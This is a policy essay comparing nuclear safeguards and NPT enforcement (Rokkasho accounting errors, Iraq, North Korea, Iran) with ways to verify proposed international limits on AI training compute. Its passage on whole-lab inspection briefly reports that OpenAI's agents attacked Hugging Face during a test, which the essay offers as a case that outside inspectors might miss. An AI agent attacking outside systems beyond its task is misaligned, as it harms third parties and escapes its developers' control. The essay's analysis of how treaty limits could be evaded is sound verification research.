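Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that inspectors could not meet their own goals at large bulk plants. Lyman (2005) revisited Miller's figures in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and found that the problem remained.

Miller's example was the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, with a capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. One significant quantity is about 0.1 per cent of the plutonium that would pass through it each year, which puts the total at about 8,000 kilograms. Measurements at reprocessing plants typically had an error of about 1 per cent, which at Rokkasho comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

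If inspectors raised an alarm at every discrepancy, they would constantly accuse honest operators. The IAEA's standard therefore allowed a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and required a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real loss. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a loss must be 3.29 times the standard error to meet both conditions. The alarm level is 1.645 standard errors, and the loss must be another 1.645 above that to trigger the alarm 95 per cent of the time. Miller calculated that with one stocktaking a year, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect at Rokkasho was 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. (His result implies a throughput of slightly under 7,500 kilograms.) On the same assumptions, stealing 8 kilograms over the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent.

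Large discrepancies have occurred at nuclear plants. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium. Much of it had stuck to the equipment, but instruments could measure such residues only to within about 15 per cent, so more than one significant quantity remained in doubt. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for. In 2003 Japan admitted a cumulative gap of 206 kilograms at the reprocessing plant on the same site, which it later revised to 59 kilograms.

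At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The first sign of the leak came from the material accounts, while several safety indicators were malfunctioning. This was eight months after the leak began, and the goal for detecting a loss of plutonium is one month.

Lyman does not claim that anybody stole plutonium in these cases, and instruments may have improved since he wrote. Cameras, seals and checks on a plant's design make theft harder even when the measurements are inconclusive. States have relied on nuclear accounting for decades despite these errors, so demanding perfect accuracy from an AI agency would be unreasonable.

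### From kilograms to operations

Each chip is a separate object with its own serial number, so inspectors can count chips without the measurement errors that occur at a reprocessing plant. They would still need an equivalent of the significant quantity to judge how many missing chips would matter. That number depends on how much training the chips could do.

The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, is a common reference chip. It performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Running at 40 per cent of that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 32,000 chips 90 days. At 2025 prices of about $31,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost around $1 billion. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the size, would take 16 chips about five years.

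MIRI's proposed ban on superintelligence sets its limits in this range. It appears in two versions, the public *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* and a longer paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They would also ban post-training (further training of a finished model, or any training of a model that existed before the treaty) above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in one place or network would have to keep it at a declared and monitored site.

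Scher and colleagues assume that a cheat would use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and would run the chips at half their maximum rate. Under these assumptions, 16 chips would be considerably more dangerous.

| Training run | Rule in MIRI's drafts | Time on 16 H100s (16-bit, 40 per cent) | Time on 16 H100s (8-bit, 50 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No oversight below this level; developers must report larger runs in advance | 18 days | 7 days |
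| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Ban on post-training above this level | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban on all training above this level | 5 years | 2 years |

The post-training limit looks hard to enforce. The owner of 16 chips could lawfully keep them at an undeclared site, download an open-weight model and exceed the limit in about ten weeks. The limit on new models is less likely to be broken, because few people would run a secret project for two to five years to produce a model that was already ordinary in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the frontier that year, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

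The two versions have different rules for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Under the public draft, a run may go ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. Scher and colleagues would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, which is stricter and would allow either country to stop the other's medium-sized projects.

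### Registers and hidden chips

Both versions give governments 120 days to register their large clusters and move them to declared sites. The register would list each cluster's location and the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and report planned transfers two weeks ahead. Broken chips would stay on the register until the agency had certified their destruction, so nobody could hide working chips by declaring them scrap.

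Inspectors could then draw up a balance much like the one for plutonium. A country that started with 50,000 chips, imported 8,000 and destroyed 1,000 under supervision should have 57,000. Suppose that 100 chips disappeared from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. That is 0.1 per cent, the same share that accounting could not reliably detect at Rokkasho. The missing chips could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under ten months at the 40 per cent rate. But if inspectors chose about 3,000 serial numbers at random and looked for those chips, they would have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one was missing. A cheat who wanted to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days would need to remove almost a third of the building's chips.

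Unregistered chips are a bigger problem, much as secret sites were for nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991. According to Scher and colleagues, a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity, and intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether the services could find one with 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts before cooling, which would not stand out in an ordinary office building.

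A treaty with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be far easier to verify than MIRI's, because a violator would need a cluster large enough to show up in satellite images and electricity records. MIRI chose a lower limit because its researchers want a margin of safety below the level where they think AI becomes dangerous.

Inspectors would also have to count computing capacity, not just chips, because each faster generation would fit the same capacity into fewer chips. Both drafts therefore measure clusters in "H100-equivalents". A single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 system already exceeds the limit of 16.

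### Better algorithms and a falling limit

Better algorithms would weaken these limits every year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so after three years a developer would need one twenty-seventh as many. A result that once took 16 chips five years would then take them about ten weeks, or less than four weeks on MIRI's faster assumptions. To keep the limit as strict as it was at first, the agency would have to reduce the permitted cluster from 16 chips to less than one.

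The threefold rate is an average of past progress, and nobody knows whether it will continue. Because the gains compound, a modest change in the rate makes a large difference. After three years, the five years would shrink to seven and a half months if efficiency doubled each year, or to two weeks if it improved fivefold each year. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same 2024 research, the transformer design that modern language models use accounted for a sevenfold reduction, equal to about two years of average progress.

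*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that experts regularly revise the compute limit using broad tests of capability, and lower it when a model matches an earlier one with less compute. That would keep the rule up to date for a while, but the limit would eventually be low enough to cover hardware that millions of people own.

MIRI's researchers would try to prevent this by banning much of the research that improves AI algorithms. They think a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations. The public draft also suggests monitoring where former AI researchers live and work. These measures are much more intrusive than counting chips, and they depend on detecting ideas, which leave no trace comparable to uranium particles.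 But without some restriction on research, a fixed compute limit would probably lose most of its value within a few years.

### Checking what declared chips do

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours at the 40 per cent rate. Inspectors could not tell from an exact chip count whether it had done so or had only been used to answer customers' questions, so they would need to monitor how the chips were used.

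Both drafts list several ways to check how chips are being used. Inspectors could measure the chips' power use, heat and network traffic. They could also require the operator to declare each job, then rerun some of the jobs to check that the results match. Slowing the connections between chips could help too, because chips training a large model together must exchange far more data than chips running separate copies of a finished model. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. These checks have no close nuclear equivalent, because an inspector who finds plutonium under an intact seal does not need to find out how it has been used.

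Baker, then at Stanford University, offered a hopeful answer in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He studied three kinds of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures, although weaker, earlier systems had missed serious violations. This record covers only a few known attempts to cheat and would not include any violations that went undetected.

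Baker then considered training runs on thousands of specialised chips with built-in verification mechanisms. He compared each obstacle that might make governments refuse inspection with one they had overcome in nuclear agreements. For example, companies would worry about revealing where their data centres were, but Washington and Moscow had told each other the locations of their nuclear missile bases. He roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres would be no higher than what states already accepted for nuclear non-proliferation. He concluded that the main foreseeable problems could become as manageable as those of nuclear verification.

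For his conclusion to hold, engineers had to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments had to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later, as they had done with nuclear safeguards.

Neither preparation is complete. Baker and several colleagues published a paper on six layers of verification in 2025, and other researchers published further designs. But a 2024 estimate had put the time needed to develop mechanisms that could resist secret tampering by a state at two to five years, and when Scher and colleagues reviewed the hardware in November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. They therefore wanted to gather chips at sites that inspectors could physically access. Governments have not created the starter system either, since the American and Chinese promises of 2026 include no inspections.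 Baker's argument that the problem is solvable still stands, but the work he considered necessary has advanced more in research than in practice.

### What 33 earlier treaties suggest

States have tried many kinds of inspection besides the IAEA's. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It uses a database of arms-control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. The paper came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

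They found that the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, while inspectors from an international institution accounted for 4.9 per cent. In treaties with more than two parties, the institutional share rose to 47.4 per cent. This is partly because two countries can arrange mutual visits far more easily than a hundred can. Under the INF Treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Soviet town of Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

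Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. Examples include the IAEA's cameras and the 337 facilities used to detect nuclear tests. By contrast, only bilateral treaties in the database protected spying by satellite and similar means, with ten clauses against interfering with such surveillance and seven bans on concealment.

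The study describes the precedent for an international inspectorate as strong for any AI treaty with many parties. Institutions supplied the inspectors in slightly less than half of its multilateral cases, which is only moderate support for that claim. For an agreement between the United States and China alone, the precedent clearly favours the two countries inspecting each other. The data show which arrangements states accepted but not whether those arrangements caught violators.

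Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new body that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They want unusual patterns of computing to trigger inspections automatically because states have been reluctant to demand special inspections of a country with a powerful protector.

Automatic triggers could reduce that problem, but they would bring back Miller's problem of false alarms. If an agency checked 1,000 data centres every month with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it would have to investigate about 50 innocent sites each month. The public MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. An agency would have to accept many wasted visits or set its alarm threshold so high that it missed small violations.

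Staffing would also be difficult. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, by the researchers' figures, whereas senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules would also need constant revision because AI capabilities change within 6 to 24 months, whereas the procedures for chemical weapons inspections have largely stayed in place since 1997.

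### Auditors inside the companies

A simpler proposal would put inspectors inside the AI companies and give them access to nearly everything. Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, set it out in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). They think human inspectors could verify a slowdown without chips that a government cannot secretly tamper with. They would like to have such chips, but disagree with sceptics who say a slowdown must wait for them.

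Under "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The companies already keep many of these records. Inspectors could also question employees and examine the hardware, and they might use AI agents to search the records for signs of a violation.

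This access would allow rules that are more precise than a compute limit and that inspectors could not check by counting chips. Inspectors could check that a company was not letting AI systems design their successors without supervision, for instance by examining the jobs that used the most compute. They could also allow post-training that made a model safer or better at medical work while forbidding training for other skills.

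To find secret projects outside the companies, Choussat and Khoja would have inspectors obtain production and sales records from the main chip suppliers. If the suppliers had made a million chips and the known projects held 900,000, inspectors would use satellite images and electricity records to look for the other 100,000. This comparison depends on accurate records. China also makes AI chips, and its government could order a domestic supplier to falsify the figures, so American inspectors would need access to factories as well as laboratories. Inspectors also couldn't rely on the last known owner to locate chips that had been smuggled.

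The obvious objection is that inspectors would learn a rival's trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that they would learn little that a determined state could not steal already, since employees change jobs, share ideas on company networks and may take bribes. But a government that knows spies take some of its secrets may still refuse to hand over the rest, particularly if it believes that its lead depends on them. The AI Frontiers article also compares the plan to the American and Soviet inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors could count the weapons without learning how to build one, whereas an AI inspector who read the code and training records would learn a good deal about how to build the model.

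The plan would probably detect a large forbidden project at a company that had admitted inspectors. It would be less reliable against systems that misbehave without their developer's knowledge. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test even though the company had access to all its own records. Outside inspectors would have the same records and less experience with the company's systems. The plan would not require new chips, but governments would have to accept much more exposure than under other plans.

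### Copied weights

Counting chips cannot reveal whether someone has copied a model's weights, and a copy is easy to hide. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Somebody with a stolen copy could run it on sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, and MIRI's draft would leave a cluster of that size undeclared.

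The same is true of open-weight models, which nobody has to steal. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and had published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could not stop people from using these models. The post-training limit is meant to stop people from improving them substantially.

This approach works only if the models already in circulation are safe enough to leave there. If a developer had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, inspectors would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive measures, which is one reason they give for agreeing on limits before such a model exists.

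## What the treaty achieved and what happened when states broke it

Inspections deter cheating only if governments expect somebody to act on the findings. The NPT's record of more than fifty years gives some idea of how often that happens. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than experts expected in the 1960s, and North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty as a non-weapon state and later tested a bomb. But governments had other reasons besides the treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the consequences of breaking it ranged from forced disarmament to none.

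### Forecasts of the 1960s and today's nine nuclear powers

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, in a history of non-proliferation for the magazine Asterisk, says the warning drew on a secret study that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then. India and South Africa followed later, and the other four never built a bomb.

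Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six warheads and later dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic help and security assurances. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten other countries that might acquire nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired them since, and Pakistan and South Africa were not members of the treaty at the time.

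Comparing the forecasts with the outcome makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because the forecasters assumed that any country able to build a bomb would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against building one. Some would probably have made the same choice without a treaty.

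The early NPT was also weak. Robichaud compares it to a "white picket fence" because it marked a boundary but did little to stop anyone crossing it. France and China did not join until 1992, and several countries with active weapons programmes also stayed out for part of that time. Membership grew from 46 to 91 countries by 1975, and India's nuclear test persuaded exporting governments to tighten their controls.

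### How much the treaty contributed

A simple comparison of members with non-members cannot show whether the treaty stopped states from seeking nuclear weapons, because states that do not want them may be more likely to join. Suppose 90 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and all join, while 10 countries want them and all stay out. No member would then pursue nuclear weapons and every non-member would, even though the treaty had not changed any government's mind.

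Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a statistical study of the years 1970 to 2000. They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate its general willingness to make such commitments. After controlling for that willingness and for other influences on a government's choice, they found that countries that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the result held up when they varied the analysis. They concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier statistical work had tended to find that membership merely reflected what governments already wanted.

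Their study is the best direct evidence for the treaty's effect, but it has limits. A government's general willingness to sign treaties is an imperfect guide to its private views on nuclear weapons. Few countries pursued the bomb in those thirty years, so how a handful of cases are classified can greatly affect the results. Countries also often joined under pressure from a powerful ally, and that pressure might have restrained them even without the treaty.

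Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), gives much of the credit to American threats. In 1976 and 1977, Congress passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to countries that imported technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium without meeting American conditions. This gave governments that depended on the United States a strong reason not to start a weapons programme. Miller found that most of the countries that went ahead after that had little American support to lose.

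He also explains why sanctions can look useless even when the threat of them works. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, and eight drop the idea because they fear US sanctions. The other two go ahead, and sanctions fail to stop them. A count of the sanctions imposed would show two failures and no successes, because it leaves out the eight governments that the threat deterred.

How well the threat worked depended on how willing the United States was to carry it out. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, but resumed large-scale aid in 1981 because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It cut off aid again in 1990, after those forces had left and when Pakistan could already build a bomb.

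Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) puts more weight on cooperation between the superpowers. In their account, the United States and the Soviet Union were each better off if neither side's allies acquired the bomb, so they worked together to keep it from almost everyone else. They offered inducements, such as civilian nuclear technology, and threatened punishment. If Coe and Vaynman are right, enforcement should weaken when the major powers fall out, as happened over Iran in 2025 and 2026.

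Alliances gave some countries another reason not to build nuclear weapons. Robichaud describes this arrangement as transactional, since a country that wanted protection from NATO or the Soviet Union had to give up its nuclear ambitions. But a guarantee was neither enough on its own nor always necessary. Britain and France built their own weapons despite American protection, and Sweden abandoned its programme without belonging to an alliance.

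South Korea's case shows how hard these causes are to separate. It ratified the NPT in April 1975 under American and Canadian pressure. The next year it cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, after Washington warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance. A statistician could count this as a success for the treaty, the threat of sanctions or the alliance, and each description would be partly true.

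Robichaud thinks a fourth influence may have mattered even more, namely a shared expectation that respectable states do not acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty helped create that expectation, and it gave governments a clear rule to enforce and inspectors to monitor compliance. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result therefore makes it reasonable to believe that the treaty reduced proliferation, but it does not show that the treaty would have done so without the backing of powerful states.

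### Iraq: the programme that inspectors missed

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a research reactor near Baghdad because Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no penalty on Israel. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret, mainly with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used during the Second World War.

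IAEA inspectors continued to visit the declared parts of Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and correctly concluded that the declared material was in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were doing some of their secret work to build a bomb in other buildings there, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

The inspectors got wider powers only because of a war that Iraq started for other reasons. It invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and within days the Security Council imposed a trade embargo. Iraq then began a crash programme to make a single bomb from its research reactors' highly enriched fuel, which was under safeguards. Bombing by an American-led coalition interrupted the work in January 1991.

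In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the Council ordered it to declare and surrender everything connected with nuclear weapons, and sent inspectors with far greater rights than the NPT allowed. Iraq denied having a programme. But a defector had told American officials about the calutrons, and on 28 June an inspection team photographed trucks carrying them away from a military site near Falluja while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. On 18 July the IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance, its first such finding against any state.

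In September inspectors discovered files on weapon design in Baghdad. Iraqi forces surrounded the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the documents. Over the next few years the inspectors supervised the destruction of the programme's main buildings and equipment, and by February 1994 they had removed the last known weapons-usable material from the country.

Iraq's disarmament was probably the most successful of any state that had broken the NPT. It happened when Iraq was under a near-total embargo, a coalition had just defeated its army, and all five permanent members of the Security Council were willing to act. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might well have finished a bomb before anyone found the programme.

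### How Iraq led to the Additional Protocol

The Agency and its members tried to prevent inspectors from missing another programme in the same way. In 1992 the Board confirmed that inspectors could demand a special inspection at an undeclared site. The Agency also began to use satellite images and intelligence supplied by governments, and to collect dust from surfaces inside nuclear plants, because a few particles can reveal undeclared enrichment.

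Other changes needed new legal authority, and on 15 May 1997 the Board approved a model text for the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must tell the Agency about its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and relevant research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also visit other places to resolve a question, which would have helped them at Tuwaitha.

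The protocol produced an encouraging result in South Korea. While preparing its first declaration in 2004, the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium four years earlier, some of it to 77 per cent. The Board expressed serious concern in November but made no finding of non-compliance and did not report the case to the Security Council. South Korea had cooperated fully and the quantities were very small, but it was also an ally of the United States, and critics contrasted the Board's leniency with its treatment of Iran.

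### Iraq in 2003: inspectors overruled

Inspectors withdrew from Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. The United States and Britain said Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme.

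The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later without the Council's authorisation. The investigators Washington sent to look for the weapons concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. Inspectors, who had missed Iraq's programme in the 1980s, correctly reported in 2003 that it no longer had one. Their methods had improved, but this did not help Iraq because the governments that wanted to remove its leader no longer relied on inspections.

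### North Korea: caught by chemistry, then left to build a bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but the agreement did not take effect until April 1992. North Korea then declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990.

IAEA scientists checked that claim by measuring the plutonium's age. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium. Extraction removes any americium already formed, so the amount in a sample shows the time since extraction. The North Korean samples pointed to several extractions between 1989 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium, which implied that North Korea had extracted more than it had admitted. The scientists could not tell whether the hidden amount was a few grams or several kilograms.

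In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors saw American satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea appeared to have hidden nuclear waste, and asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider, but imposed no sanctions, which China opposed. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, after talks with the United States and one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

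The dispute grew more dangerous in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The Clinton administration sought sanctions and drew up plans to bomb the site, although a war could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and helped restart negotiations. Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring. In return it was to receive two reactors harder to use for weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

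The freeze stopped plutonium production at the declared site for eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, because it had used all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The Board reported the case to the Security Council again in February, but the Council took no action.

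North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later, and more than 13 years after the Board's first finding, the Council unanimously imposed sanctions. The Council made them much harsher after later tests, with Chinese support, but by 2017 North Korea had carried out six tests and developed missiles that might reach the United States. Co-operation has since broken down. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

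The inspectors did their job well in 1992, exposing North Korea's false declaration within months of arriving. The United States and South Korea feared a war, and China feared North Korea's collapse, so none of them was willing to force the country to comply. The negotiated freeze delayed its weapons programme for longer than anything the UN Security Council did.

### Iran: from exposure in 2002 to the nuclear deal

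Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that it was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran replied that its safeguards terms did not yet require it to declare Natanz, because it had not brought nuclear material there. But inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found in 2003 that Iran had broken its obligations for years by importing uranium, enriching some of it and extracting a little plutonium without reporting it.

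Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol. While those talks seemed promising, the IAEA Board criticised Iran but avoided a formal finding of non-compliance. Iran resumed work on uranium in August 2005, and the Board made that finding on 24 September. It reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006.

The UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in July 2006, and Iran refused. On 23 December the Council imposed its first sanctions, which banned trade in sensitive nuclear and missile goods and froze the assets of certain people and companies. Russia and China voted for them after negotiating a weaker text. The Council added sanctions until June 2010, but Iran kept expanding its programme and had installed roughly 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. Separate American and European measures against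 Iran's oil trade and banks did more damage to its economy and helped bring it into serious negotiations.

In July 2015 Iran made a deal with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. It agreed to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and apply the Additional Protocol again. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

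The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and asked the IAEA to monitor Iran's commitments for as long as they lasted. It also asked the Agency's head to report any reasonable grounds for concern to the Board and the Council at the same time (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). This was quicker than the usual process, in which the Board votes to refer a case to the Council.

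Resolution 2231 also reversed the normal effect of the veto. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, an arrangement diplomats called "snapback". Any permanent member could block that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, because he thought its terms were too weak. About a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60 per cent that April.

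### The finding of June 2025 and the attacks that followed

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain despite the Agency's years of investigation, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

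The Board's finding gave nobody legal authority to use force, and Israel had clearly prepared its attack well before the vote. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's head, said soon afterwards that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Israel and the United States acted on their own judgement of how close Iran was to a bomb, as Israel had done in Iraq in 1981.

The Agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. An Iranian law suspending their access took effect on 2 July, according to the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2025). On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections.

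Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany had triggered snapback on 28 August. Russia and China proposed a delay but did not get enough votes, and the UN sanctions returned a month later. Iran then declared the Cairo agreement void. Grossi told the Board that by 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025).

Snapback worked as its designers intended, but governments still have to carry out the sanctions. Russia and China reject them as unlawful. Iran argues that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, along with all reporting duties under it, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026). Western governments reply that the older sanctions came back into force three weeks earlier.

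The United States and Israel started a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that early in the fighting they struck Natanz once and projectiles landed near the Bushehr power station at least three times. Grossi told a special session of the Board on 2 March that monitors had detected no unusual radiation (IAEA, 2026).

In June the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Iran did not comply, and on 9 September the Board reported the country to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, replied that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged plants "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

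Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any new pressure. They could not block a discussion, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In late October the Council voted 11 to 2 to hear Grossi, with Russia and China against, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. No new sanctions had followed by early December.

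### Missing uranium and Iran's place in the treaty

Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The Straits Times reported that the Agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much survived.

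In the autumn of 2026, inspectors could visit only one Iranian facility, Bushehr, a power reactor that uses Russian fuel. In a November report to the Board, the Agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, and asked for "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. This means that inspectors have lost track of the material they most need to watch, not that they have found a diversion.

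On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear programme, Mohammad Eslami, said the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Iran is therefore bargaining with inspections that its safeguards agreement already requires it to allow.

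Iran still belonged to the NPT in early December 2026. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said on 9 November that Iran had not suspended its commitments under the treaty, according to Outlook India's *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb*. But some politicians want to leave. Ahmad Bakhshayesh, a member of parliament's national security committee, argued that if Iran changed its policy, it should build a bomb first and withdraw afterwards.

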